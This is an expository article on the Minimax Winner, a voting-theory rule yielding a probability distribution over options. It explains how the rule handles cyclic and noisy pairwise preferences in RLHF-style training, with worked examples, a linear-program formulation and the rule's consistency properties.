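# The Minimax Winner: combining cyclic and noisy preferences, and training policies toward the result

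## Learning from pairwise preferences, and when one score cannot express them

The Minimax Winner is a rule from voting theory for choosing among options using only pairwise comparisons. It gives a probability distribution over the options rather than a single winner, chosen so that no option beats a random draw from it more than half the time. Machine-learning researchers adopted the rule because much AI training also relies on pairwise comparisons. People choose the better of two outputs, and a learning algorithm has to turn thousands of these choices into one way of behaving.

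### Why raters compare instead of scoring

People can easily recognise when some goals have been met, even though the goals are hard to write down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. It is unclear how to express success as a function of the robot's sensor readings, but most people could watch two attempts and pick the better one.

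Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons rather than numerical scores because people found comparisons easier to give in some domains, and they were just as useful for learning. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) makes a similar point about web search, where user feedback is considerably more reliable as a relative judgement than as an absolute label. Part of the reason is presumably that comparisons don't require a shared scale. With scores, one rater's 4 out of 5 may be another's 3, and a single rater's standard can drift over an afternoon.

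A comparison shows which of two options the rater prefers, but not by how much. Some interfaces do ask how strongly the rater prefers one response, for instance on an eight-point scale, but Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers then reduce the answer to which response won before training on it. The winning response also need not be good, since it only has to be better than the other one.

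### From comparisons to a trained policy

Developers usually use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to turn comparisons into behaviour. They train a policy, which is a rule, possibly randomised, for choosing actions or writing responses. For a chatbot, the starting policy is a language model that can already follow instructions. RLHF then has three steps.

First, the policy produces pairs of outputs and raters choose between them. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, the outputs were one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors took three to five seconds on an average comparison, and about an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

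Second, the developer fits a reward model, a learned function r that gives each output a single score. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

Pr(x preferred to y) = exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + exp(r(y))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x) − r(y))))

The predicted probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. With equal scores, each output has a 50% chance of being chosen. A difference of 0.85 gives the higher-scoring output a 70% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. Training adjusts r to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible, which pushes the score of each chosen output above that of the rejected one.

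The Bradley-Terry model constrains the strength of preferences as well as their order. Suppose raters prefer a to b 70% of the time and b to c 70% of the time. Because score differences add up, the model must predict that raters prefer a to c about 84% of the time, whatever they would say when comparing that pair.

Third, a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so that its outputs earn higher scores. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the usual objective for language models, which comes to this:

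maximise: average reward − λ × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

The reference policy is the starting model, KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another), and λ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. When λ is small, even a slight difference between two responses' scores can shift much of the policy's probability from one to the other.

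RLHF is now only one of several methods used in this stage of training. Lambert describes it alongside imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Preference training mostly covers what a program cannot check, such as style and tone.

### The preference function

A reward model attaches a number to each option. A preference function attaches a number to each pair of options, which leaves room for patterns that no set of scores can reproduce. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, define it as

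P(x, y) = 2 × Pr(x preferred to y) − 1

P ranges from −1, where y always wins, to 1, where x always wins, and 0 means an even split. Each value of P is a margin. A margin of 0.4 means that x wins 70% of the time.

The function is antisymmetric, meaning that P(x, y) = −P(y, x). If x wins with probability p, then y wins with probability 1 − p (a tie counts as half a win for each side), so P(y, x) = 2(1 − p) − 1 = −(2p − 1). Antisymmetry also implies that P(x, x) = 0. Dudík and colleagues arrange the margins in a square table, the preference matrix, and assume nothing else about it. In particular, they do not assume that if a beats b and b beats c, then a beats c.

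Any reward model produces a preference function, by way of the Bradley-Terry formula. The converse fails, and three raters are enough to show it.

### Three consistent raters and a cycle

Suppose that three raters rank three answers to the same question.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | a | b | c |
| Rater 2 | b | c | a |
| Rater 3 | c | a | b |

Each rater is consistent and could score the three answers, say as 3, 2 and 1. Raters 1 and 3 prefer a to b, raters 1 and 2 prefer b to c, and raters 2 and 3 prefer c to a. Each majority is two to one, so the margins P(a, b), P(b, c) and P(c, a) all equal 1/3. Although each rater is consistent, the group's preferences form a cycle, which makes them intransitive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces this observation, known as Condorcet's paradox, to a 1785 essay by the French mathematician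 Nicolas de Condorcet.

A reward model that agreed with all three majorities would need r(a) > r(b), r(b) > r(c) and r(c) > r(a). Add up the three differences:

(r(a) − r(b)) + (r(b) − r(c)) + (r(c) − r(a)) = 0

Three positive numbers cannot sum to zero, so no such scores exist. A bigger reward model or more comparisons from the same raters would not help. Replacing the Bradley-Terry formula would not help either, because the argument assumes only that the option with the higher score should win the majority.

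### Cycles, noise and preferences over time

Papers on preference learning often mention cyclic preferences together with two other difficulties: stochastic preferences, where the same comparison does not always have the same outcome, and non-Markovian preferences, which concern whole sequences of events. A person can have any one of these without the others.

Preferences can form a cycle even without noise. Suppose someone choosing between two flats ignores a rent difference of 50 a month and takes the larger one, but takes the cheaper one once the difference reaches 100. Three flats cost 900, 950 and 1,000, and each more expensive flat is larger. This person will always choose the 950 flat over the 900 flat, the 1,000 flat over the 950 flat, and the 900 flat over the 1,000 flat. Swamy and colleagues cite psychological research, going back to the 1960s, that found intransitive choices in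 individuals as well as groups, though how often cycles occur in practice is a separate empirical question.

Stochastic preferences are more familiar. A person choosing between coffee and tea on ten mornings may choose coffee on seven of them, a margin of 0.4. A group of ten people in which seven always want coffee and three always want tea has the same margin, so the preference function does not distinguish the two cases. Standard RLHF does not distinguish them either. According to Halpern and colleagues, it treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around one shared truth.

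The Bradley-Terry model can represent preferences that are only noisy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) presents the formula as, among other things, a model of how an unreliable rater answers. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, reasoning that people make some mistakes even when the better clip is obvious. This limits the predicted probability that a rater picks the better clip to 95%.

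Noise causes problems later, in the optimisation step. Swamy and colleagues imagine two options, each the favourite of half the raters. The two options should have equal scores, but a small fitting error will put one slightly ahead. A policy trained to maximise the score may then choose that option almost every time, so chance variation in the data determines which half of the raters almost never get their favourite.

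Non-Markovian preferences arise when a policy acts over many steps. A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions in one episode, and Christiano and colleagues scored a clip of a trajectory by adding up a reward for each step. Such a sum cannot express some reasonable preferences. For example, a listener who likes songs X and Y but dislikes hearing the same song twice in a row would prefer the playlist XY to XX, and YX to YY. If every song had a fixed score, the first preference would require Y to score higher than X, and the second would require X to score higher than Y. The listener's ranking contains no cycle and no noise, and giving each playlist a single score would express it.

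The remedy here is to let the score depend on more of the history. For the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues let the reward depend on the preceding four observations, and they suggested a recurrent network (one that carries information forward from step to step) for rewards that depend on the whole sequence. Reward models for chatbots usually score the complete response at once, so they do not need to sum over steps. Giving the reward model more of each option cannot resolve a cycle, because the contradiction is between whole options.

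### Three ways of naming a winner

Voting theorists have long disagreed about how to choose a winner from pairwise results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives an example with 21 voters and four candidates. Three voters rank them A, B, C, D; five rank them A, C, B, D; seven rank them B, D, C, A; and six rank them C, B, D, A. The table shows how many voters prefer the row candidate to the column candidate, followed by two scores calculated from those counts.

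| | vs A | vs B | vs C | vs D | Borda score | Copeland score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0.38 | 0 |
| B | 13 | – | 10 | 21 | 0.70 | 2 |
| C | 13 | 11 | – | 14 | 0.60 | 3 |
| D | 13 | 0 | 7 | – | 0.32 | 1 |

A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in pairwise comparison. Here C is the Condorcet winner, since it defeats A by 13 to 8, B by 11 to 10 and D by 14 to 7. An option's Copeland score is the number of other options it beats by majority, so a Condorcet winner always has the highest possible score.

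The Borda score is an option's average win rate against all the other options. B has the highest score, with 44 of a possible 63 votes across its three contests. It loses to C by a single vote but beats D by 21 to 0. The size of that win raises B's Borda score, while the Copeland score counts it the same as any other win. Condorcet and his contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda argued over cases like this in the eighteenth century, and philosophers still defend both sides.

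The names vary slightly across fields. Swamy and colleagues define a "Copeland Winner" as the option with the largest sum of margins. When margins are fractions, as they are here, that sum ranks the options by Borda score and would select B.

None of these measures separates the options in the three raters' cycle. There is no Condorcet winner, since each option loses to one of the others. Each option wins two thirds of the votes in one contest and one third in the other, which gives all three a Borda score of 0.5 and a Copeland score of 1.

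### A game with no best move

Rock-paper-scissors has the same structure, and its players know to mix their moves to avoid being predictable. It is a two-player zero-sum game, meaning that whatever one player gains the other loses, and both players move at the same time. A win scores 1, a loss scores −1 and a draw scores 0. No single move is best, because every move loses to another.

A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over moves. If a player chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds, draws a quarter and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 a round. If the player instead chooses each move a third of the time, the opponent wins, draws and loses equally often whatever they play, so their average gain is zero.

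Dudík and colleagues treat a preference matrix as a game of this kind. Each player picks an option, and the first player receives the margin of their option over the opponent's. For the three raters, the game is rock-paper-scissors with stakes of 1/3 instead of 1.

A policy trained on these raters' comparisons is in the same situation as the player. If it always gives answer a, two out of three raters would prefer c. If it switches to c, two out of three would prefer b, and if it switches to b, two out of three would prefer a. No answer is best, so a reward model that ranks one first does so because of noise. The learner needs a different target, one that exists for every preference function and still selects the best option whenever there is one.

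## What the Minimax Winner is and how to calculate it

The margins allow an exact definition of the Minimax Winner. Write p(a) for the probability that a distribution p gives to option a. Then p is a Minimax Winner if

Σ p(a) × P(a, b) ≥ 0 for every option b

where the sum runs over all options a. The left-hand side is p's expected margin against b. The condition means that b beats a random draw from p at most half the time, counting a tie as half a win.

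In the three raters' cycle, giving each answer a probability of 1/3 satisfies the condition. Against c, a has a margin of −1/3, b has a margin of 1/3 and c ties, so the expected margin is 0. The expected margins against a and b are also 0.

It is enough to check p against single options. If the rival also randomises, p's expected margin is an average of its margins against single options, so it is at least 0 when all of those margins are. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, describe such distributions as "probabilistic weak Condorcet winners". A weak Condorcet winner is an option that beats or ties every other option, and here the winner is a distribution over options.

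The guarantee holds on average over draws from p and over raters, so most raters may still prefer another answer to a particular draw.

### Why a Minimax Winner always exists

In the proof, the two players of the game described earlier pick distributions p and q, and the first player receives the expected margin of p over q:

P(p, q) = Σ p(a) × q(b) × P(a, b), summed over all pairs a, b

Suppose the first player has to announce p before the opponent chooses q. The most the first player can guarantee is max over p of min over q of P(p, q). If the opponent has to announce first, the first player can expect min over q of max over p of P(p, q). Knowing the other side's choice can only help, so the second number is at least as large as the first. In rock-paper-scissors with single moves, whoever announces first loses, so the two numbers are −1 and 1, the widest possible gap.

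John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that the two numbers are equal in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves, provided both players can randomise. This common number is the value of the game, v. A player can therefore announce a well-chosen mixture without doing worse.

Antisymmetry then determines v. It carries over from single options to distributions, so P(p, q) = −P(q, p). Therefore

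v = max over p of min over q of P(p, q)
= max over p of min over q of −P(q, p)
= −(min over p of max over q of P(q, p))
= −v

The expression in brackets is the number we get when the opponent announces first, with p and q swapped, so it equals v. Therefore v = −v, which means v = 0.

*The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Brandl, 2016) gives a more intuitive reason. Either player can secure a payoff of 0 by copying the opponent's strategy, because any distribution ties with itself. Copying requires knowing that strategy in advance, so it doesn't prove by itself that a Minimax Winner exists, but the minimax theorem removes this requirement.

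Some distribution p therefore guarantees an expected margin of at least 0 against every option, which makes it a Minimax Winner by definition. The proof requires a finite list of options and an antisymmetric table, and it still holds when preferences are intransitive, raters disagree or no underlying score exists.

Some papers state the result in win probabilities instead of margins, so an even split is 1/2 rather than 0. *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (2026) uses the name "Condorcet game" and gives its value as 1/2, while *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), which applies the rule to comparisons between AI agents, uses margins and gives 0.

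Swamy and colleagues define the Minimax Winner as a pair of strategies, one for each player. They prove that at least one such pair gives both players the same strategy, so a single distribution is enough to describe it.

### When the winner has to mix

An option can be a Minimax Winner on its own only if it loses to no other option. *Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games* (2010) gives the same condition for games. A finite symmetric zero-sum game has a solution in single moves unless every move loses to some other move, which makes it a generalised form of rock-paper-scissors. With two options, mixing is never necessary, because one of them wins or they tie.

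If there is a Condorcet winner, the Minimax Winner chooses it every time. Every other option has a negative margin against the Condorcet winner, so giving any of them some probability would make the expected margin against it negative. In the election with 21 voters, the Minimax Winner is therefore C with probability 1, even though B has the highest Borda score.

### The linear program

Given a complete table of margins, a standard solver can find a Minimax Winner. The unknowns are the probabilities p(a) and a guaranteed margin v:

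maximise v
subject to Σ p(a) × P(a, b) ≥ v for every option b
Σ p(a) = 1
p(a) ≥ 0 for every option a

This is a linear program because the quantity to maximise and all the constraints are linear in the unknowns. Solvers handle such problems in polynomial time. The existence proof shows that the best v is always 0, so we could fix v at 0 and look for any p that meets the constraints. But keeping v as an unknown provides a check, since a best v other than 0 points to a mistake in the table.

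The table is usually the harder part, because n options have n(n − 1)/2 margins to estimate, which is 3 for three options and 499,500 for a thousand. A language model has too many possible responses to list, so training methods can only approximate the winner. Dudík and colleagues define an ε-approximate winner as a distribution whose expected margin against every rival is at least −ε. Such a distribution wins at least 1/2 − ε/2 of its comparisons, or 45% when ε = 0.1.

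The options can also be whole policies. Dudík and colleagues consider a learner that sees some context, such as a search query, before acting. They define the margin between two policies as the average margin between their chosen actions across contexts. The resulting table is huge but still antisymmetric, and its Minimax Winner is a distribution over policies. The guarantee then covers only rival policies in the chosen class. It also holds only on average across contexts, so the winner may do poorly on a particular query.

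Swamy and colleagues point out that a learner can store a single policy instead of a distribution over policies if the policy class is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. The average of the policies, weighted by the distribution, is a single randomised policy with the same margins. Such a class has infinitely many members, so they use Sion's 1958 extension of the minimax theorem to show that a Minimax Winner exists.

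### A worked example

Swamy and colleagues give an example with three options and unequal margins. Raters prefer a to b 70% of the time and always prefer b to c and c to a. The table shows the margin of the row option over the column option.

| | vs a | vs b | vs c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.4 | −1 |
| b | −0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| c | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Every option loses to another, so the winner has to mix. Each column gives one condition:

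against a: p(c) − 0.4 × p(b) ≥ 0
against b: 0.4 × p(a) − p(c) ≥ 0
against c: p(b) − p(a) ≥ 0

The conditions link up into a chain:

p(c) ≥ 0.4 × p(b) ≥ 0.4 × p(a) ≥ p(c)

The chain starts and ends with the same number, so all its terms must be equal. Therefore p(a) = p(b) and p(c) = 0.4 × p(a). The probabilities add up to 1, so 2.4 × p(a) = 1 and p(a) = 5/12. The Minimax Winner assigns probability 5/12 to a, 5/12 to b and 1/6 to c, and no other distribution meets the conditions.

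The next table checks this against each rival. Each entry is the probability of a draw multiplied by its margin.

| Rival | Draw of a | Draw of b | Draw of c | Expected margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 5/12 × (−0.4) = −1/6 | 1/6 × 1 = 1/6 | 0 |
| b | 5/12 × 0.4 = 1/6 | 0 | 1/6 × (−1) = −1/6 | 0 |
| c | 5/12 × (−1) = −5/12 | 5/12 × 1 = 5/12 | 0 | 0 |

The same steps solve any cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a:

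p(a) : p(b) : p(c) = P(b, c) : P(c, a) : P(a, b)

Each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Option c is included to deter a rival who always plays a. Such a rival gains only 0.4 when the draw is b and loses 1 when the draw is c, so c needs only the smallest probability, even though it beats a every time. If raters came to prefer a to b every time, c would need a higher probability to deter that rival, and all three probabilities would become 1/3. The increase in a's popularity would therefore reduce its probability from 5/12 to 1/3.

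No group of consistent raters could produce exactly these margins. Anyone who prefers b to c and c to a should also prefer b to a, yet here raters choose a over b 70% of the time. As a result, the Minimax Winner returns c one time in six, although every rater prefers b to c.

Consistent raters can produce the same probabilities. Multiplying every margin by the same positive number leaves the conditions unchanged, so only the ratio between the margins matters. Suppose 24 consistent raters vote: seven rank the options a, b, c; ten rank them b, c, a; and seven rank them c, a, b. Then a beats b by 14 to 10, b beats c by 17 to 7, and c beats a by 17 to 7. The margins are 4/24, 10/24 and 10/24, in the same ratio as 0.4, 1 and 1. The Minimax Winner is again 5/12, 5/12 and 1/6, but this time seven raters prefer c to b.

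All three expected margins are 0, as they always are for options that the winner uses. The expected margin of p against itself is 0, and it is a weighted average of p's margins against the options it uses. None of those margins is negative, so they must all be 0. Options outside the mixture can do worse. If a fourth option, d, lost to each of the others 80% of the time, the Minimax Winner would give it no probability and have an expected margin of 0.6 against it.

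### When there is only one winner

Ties can produce more than one Minimax Winner. If raters split evenly between two options, every distribution over the two qualifies, including the one that always chooses the first. Any weighted average of two Minimax Winners is also one, so there is either one winner or infinitely many.

There is rarely more than one Minimax Winner. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) shows that whenever a set of preferences has several winners, an arbitrarily small change in the shares of voters can leave just one. *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (2021) describes the margin tables with several winners as negligible.

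There is always a single winner when an odd number of voters each rank the options without ties. Every majority then leads by an odd number of votes, such as 11 to 10, and Laffond and colleagues proved in 1997 that a symmetric zero-sum game has only one solution when the payoffs between different moves are all odd integers. Brandl and Brandt note that if an electorate has several winners, adding one voter with any strict ranking leaves exactly one. An even number of voters can also produce a single winner, as in the example with 24 raters.

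Even when the Minimax Winner is unique, a small error in the estimated preferences can change it a lot. Brandl and colleagues describe the two-option case, in which the rule gives probability 1 to whichever option has more than half the votes. If the true split is even but the estimate is 50.5%, the rule picks the slight favourite every time, as a policy trained to maximise a reward model's score might. Estimation error affects the winner's guaranteed margin much less than its probabilities. If no estimated margin is wrong by more than δ, the winner calculated from those estimates has a true expected margin of at least −δ against any rival.

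Brandl also proves that a unique winner always mixes an odd number of options. The proof relies on the fact that an antisymmetric table M with an odd number of rows has determinant 0. Transposing M leaves its determinant unchanged but reverses the sign of every entry, and with an odd number of rows this reverses the sign of the determinant too:

det(M) = det(Mᵀ) = det(−M) = −det(M)

Some set of weights, not all zero, therefore gives a margin of 0 against every option. With three options, the weights are P(b, c), P(c, a) and P(a, b), as in the formula for the cycle. In a cycle, all three have the same sign, so dividing by their sum turns them into probabilities.

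Brandl shows that in random games, such as those with margins drawn independently from a normal distribution, every set with an odd number of options is equally likely to be the set given positive probability by the Minimax Winner. With n options, each such set has a 1/2^(n−1) chance. With three options, the winner is a single option with probability 3/4 and a mix of all three with probability 1/4. With ten options, the chance of a single winner is 10/512, or about 2%.

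People's preferences are more orderly than that. Brandl and colleagues cite simulated elections from 2014 in which the average mixture contained fewer than four options, even with 30 to choose from.

### Counting votes or counting majorities

The calculations so far use the size of each margin. An older version of the rule uses only which option wins each majority, replacing every positive margin with 1 and every negative margin with −1. In the worked example, this changes P(a, b) from 0.4 to 1, so the formula gives 1/3 to each option.

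The graded version guarantees that a random rater prefers the rival at most half the time. The majority-only version guarantees that, if the whole group votes on each draw, the rival wins no more of those votes than it loses.

A distribution can meet one guarantee and fail the other. If each option has probability 1/3, the expected margin against b in the original table is (0.4 + 0 − 1)/3 = −0.2, so raters prefer b 60% of the time. If a, b and c have probabilities 5/12, 5/12 and 1/6, a rival who always plays a wins the group's vote 5/12 of the time and loses it 2/12 of the time.

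In *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes*, Brandl, Brandt and Stricker call the majority-only version C1 and the graded version C2, and complain that people often ignore the differences between them. Fishburn's 1984 definition covers both, because it allows any odd function of the margins (one where reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output). Another such function cubes the margins, which in the worked example turns 0.4 into 0.064 and changes the probabilities to roughly 48%, 48% and 3%.

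The choice between the majority-only and graded versions affects what training data must be kept. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent alignment projects reduce the raters' votes on each pair to a majority label. A Minimax Winner computed from those labels would be the majority-only version. Computing the graded version requires the vote counts, or at least several independent judgements of each pair.

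### One rule with several names

Researchers in several fields came up with the rule separately. The French mathematician Germain Kreweras proposed the majority-only version in 1965, and Peter Fishburn developed the general rule in 1984. Voting theorists usually call the resulting probability distributions over the alternatives maximal lotteries. Brandl and colleagues list later rediscoveries by economists, mathematicians, political scientists and computer scientists.

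In 2015, Dudík and colleagues introduced the name "von Neumann winner" to machine learning, after John von Neumann, who proved the minimax theorem. Swamy and colleagues went back to "Minimax Winner" because they considered it the older name in voting theory. They cite Kreweras and Fishburn for the concept, along with Paul Simpson (1969) and Gerald Kramer (1973).

The last two citations can mislead. Voting theorists associate Simpson and Kramer with a different rule, often called minimax or Simpson-Kramer, which picks a single option. For each option, it finds the worst margin against any rival, and then it chooses the option whose worst margin is least bad:

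Simpson-Kramer: choose the option x that maximises min over y of P(x, y)
Minimax Winner: choose the distribution p that maximises min over y of P(p, y)

In the worked example, the worst margin is −1 for a (against c), −1 for c (against b) and −0.4 for b (against a), so the Simpson-Kramer rule picks b. The table compares this choice with the two mixtures, using the original margins for all three.

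| Choice | vs a | vs b | vs c | Worst margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always b (Simpson-Kramer) | −0.4 | 0 | 1 | −0.4 |
| 1/3 each (majority-only version) | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 5/12, 5/12, 1/6 (Minimax Winner) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A policy that always gives b does very well against c, but raters prefer a to b 70% of the time. The Minimax Winner gives up that advantage to remove the weakness against a.

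The two rules agree when there is a Condorcet winner. They differ when every option loses to some other option, because any single choice then has a negative worst margin, while a suitable mixture still guarantees a margin of at least 0. In the three raters' cycle, the Simpson-Kramer rule ranks the answers equally, since each has a worst margin of −1/3.

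## What the rule guarantees as a voting method

Voting theorists test a rule by checking how its choice changes when the voters or the options change. The Minimax Winner does unusually well on these tests, and two theorems show that it is the only rule that passes certain combinations of them. It fails others, including a form of independence that one machine-learning paper claims it satisfies.

### Which options can get any probability

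The Minimax Winner always chooses a Condorcet winner when there is one, however many weaker answers the dataset contains. When there is none, it chooses only from the Smith set, the smallest group whose members each beat every option outside it. Suppose a distribution p gave some probability to options outside the set. A rival could copy p but redraw until the result was in the set. The rival would tie with p's draws from inside the set and beat its draws from outside, so p would lose overall. (If p used only outside options, any member of the set would beat it.) If three good answers form a cycle, a fourth answer that loses to all of them therefore gets no probability.

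The rule also gives no probability to an option that every rater ranks below some other option, a result that Brandl and colleagues credit to Fishburn. Suppose every rater ranks b above c, but a Minimax Winner gives c some probability. Anyone who prefers c to a third option also prefers b to it, so moving c's probability to b would make the mixture do better against b and no worse against any other option. The new mixture would still be a Minimax Winner, and it would beat b while giving b some probability. That is impossible, because a Minimax Winner ties with every option to which it gives probability.

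This argument needs consistent raters, which is why it doesn't rule out c in the worked example.

### Many copies of one answer

Options are clones if every rater ranks them next to each other. A voting rule is cloning-consistent if adding clones of one option does not change any other option's probability of being chosen.

Clones are common in preference data because, as Halpern and colleagues explain, candidate responses come from a model whose output concentrates around a few ways of answering, so the same answer can appear in many wordings. The number of wordings reflects how the developer sampled the responses, not what people prefer, but it can affect a clone-sensitive reward model's scores.

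The Minimax Winner is cloning-consistent. Suppose the worked example had a hundred paraphrases of c, all with the same margins against a and b. Together they would get the 1/6 that c had alone, and a and b would keep 5/12 each. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) states the same property for comparisons between AI models, where a developer who entered ten copies of one model would not reduce any other model's share.

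The rule also satisfies a stronger property called composition-consistency, so it divides the clones' share among them as it would if they were the only options. If raters prefer one wording of c to each of the others, that wording gets the whole 1/6.

Real paraphrases are only approximately clones, so the guarantee can fail. Suppose raters prefer a to b 50.5% of the time, so the rule always gives a. Now add a paraphrase of a that wins 51% of comparisons with a but only 49.5% with b. The three options form a cycle, and the formula for cycles raises b's probability from 0 to 1/2 and gives each version of a 1/4. This change has little effect on win rates, since a policy that always gave a would still lose to no rival more than 51% of the time.

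### Adding raters

If two groups of raters judge the same options and the same distribution is a Minimax Winner for each group, it is also a Minimax Winner for the two groups combined. Voting theorists call this property population-consistency, and they call a slightly stronger form reinforcement. The property holds because the combined margins are a weighted average of the two groups' margins. If the distribution's expected margin against a rival is at least 0 in each group, it is also at least 0 in the average.

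A developer who merges two datasets needs to give both the same weight on every pair. Suppose two datasets contain the same cycle, with margins of 0.2 in the first and 0.8 in the second. The rule gives a, b and c a probability of 1/3 each on either dataset. If the merged data take the a–b comparisons from the first dataset and the rest from the second, the margins become 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8, and the probabilities change to 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9.

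The stronger form requires the merged group to have no winners except those both groups share. Brandl and colleagues point out that the rule can fail this when there are ties. If three raters form a cycle and three others hold exactly the reverse rankings, each group's only winner is the distribution that gives each of the three options probability 1/3. When the groups merge, their votes cancel out and every distribution wins.

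Under some voting rules, a rater can get a better result by abstaining than by voting. Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer call this the no-show paradox in *Incentives for Participation and Abstention in Probabilistic Social Choice*, and extend its study to rules that use chance.

For the Minimax Winner, let p be the winner without the new rater and q the winner with them. Counting margins in votes,

new rater's margin(q, p) = everyone's margin(q, p) − the others' margin(q, p)

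The first term on the right is at least 0 because q is a winner for everyone. The second is at most 0 because p is a winner for the others. The new rater's own margin is therefore at least 0, so they are at least as likely to prefer a draw from q to a draw from p as the reverse.

A rater who joins can still lose out if they care about how much better or worse the result is. If three of ten raters rank the options a, b, c, four rank them b, c, a, and three rank them c, a, b, the Minimax Winner is 40% a, 40% b and 20% c. When an eleventh rater joins with the ranking a, b, c, the probabilities become 5/11, 3/11 and 3/11 (about 45%, 27% and 27%). The new rater's favourite is now more likely, but so is their last choice, and if they like b almost as much as a, they would have done better to abstain.

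### The only rule with both kinds of consistency

Many rules satisfy some of these properties. In their 2016 *Econometrica* paper, Brandl and colleagues proved that only one satisfies both population-consistency and composition-consistency.

The theorem covers rules that take the share of voters holding each strict ranking and return a set of probability distributions. The rule must work for every finite set of options from an infinite supply. If it returns two distributions, it must also return every mixture of them. Its output must vary continuously with the voters' shares, in a technical sense that allows for ties. With one voter and two options, it must choose the option the voter prefers. The sets of preferences for which it returns more than one distribution must be negligible. Under these conditions, a rule satisfies both kinds of consistency if and only if it returns exactly the Minimax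 Winners.

Neither kind of consistency is enough by itself. Random dictatorship, which picks a voter at random and chooses that voter's favourite, satisfies population-consistency but not composition-consistency. A rule that cubes the margins before solving the game satisfies composition-consistency but violates population-consistency.

Rules that only name one or more winning options, without probabilities, cannot satisfy both. They cannot even combine population-consistency with the weaker clone property. A second version of the theorem uses this weaker property and also requires the rule to choose a Condorcet winner. The Minimax Winner is again the only rule that qualifies.

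In their 2026 note, Brandl and Brandt extend the theorem to a finite number of voters. They show that this version requires an infinite supply of options, because with any finite supply of at least four, other rules also satisfy both kinds of consistency. A language model with a maximum response length has an enormous but finite number of possible responses, so the theorem does not strictly apply. But according to the note, any rule with both kinds of consistency would still return approximate Minimax Winners.

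### A restricted escape from Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, any voting method that always produces a transitive group ranking and meets two modest conditions must copy the preferences of one person. The first condition, Pareto optimality, is that if everyone prefers x to y, the group does too. The second, independence of irrelevant alternatives, is that the group's preference between x and y depends only on individuals' preferences between x and y.

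*Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) shows that the conditions are compatible with treating everyone equally if outcomes are lotteries (probability distributions over options) and the group's preferences between lotteries need not be transitive. The preferences must instead be continuous, be preserved under mixing (if p and q are both better than r, so is any mixture of p and q) and meet a symmetry condition. These requirements guarantee a lottery to which the group prefers no other.

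The theorem assumes at least five options and a method that treats all voters alike. The set of permitted preferences must also treat all options alike, and it must include complete indifference and the reverse of every preference in the set. Finally, it must let a voter place any four options above some fifth one without changing their preferences among the four.

Only one method is then possible. Under it, lottery p beats lottery q when a random voter is more likely to prefer a draw from p to a draw from q than the reverse. The lotteries that no other lottery beats are exactly the Minimax Winners.

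This works only if every voter compares lotteries by which one is more likely to give the option they prefer. Someone who ranks a above b and b above c must prefer a lottery with a 2/3 chance of a and a 1/3 chance of c to getting b for certain, however terrible c is. Brandl and Brandt cite experiments in which people often compared lotteries this way. But if voters maximise expected utility, the conditions are compatible only when each voter sorts the options into two classes, such as acceptable and unacceptable. The method then reduces to approval voting.

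Comparing lotteries in this way can also make a voter's own preferences cyclic. A voter who ranks four options a, b, c, d from best to worst must prefer c for certain to a lottery with a 2/5 chance of a and a 3/5 chance of d. The voter must also prefer that lottery to one with a 3/5 chance of b and a 2/5 chance of d, and the second lottery to c.

The independence condition is also limited to cases where some options are unavailable but every lottery over the rest remains possible. If it also covered cases where particular lotteries are unavailable, the conditions would be incompatible again.

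### What happens when an option is added

In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues recommend the Minimax Winner for language models, partly because they consider it robust to irrelevant alternatives. They define this robustness to mean that the choice between a and b should depend only on how people rank a and b relative to each other. The worked example shows that the Minimax Winner doesn't meet this condition.

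| Options available | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 1 | 0 | – |
| a, b and c | 5/12 | 5/12 | 1/6 |

Raters prefer a to b 70% of the time in both rows, but adding c changes how the rule chooses between them. The rule always chooses a when a and b are the only options, and gives them equal probabilities when c is added.

Even when every voter's preferences are transitive, the rule lacks regularity, the property that adding a new option never increases an existing option's probability. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) gives an example with three such voters, two of whom prefer one option to another. The losing option has a probability of 0 when only those two are available, but adding a third option that completes a cycle in the majority preferences raises that probability to 1/3.

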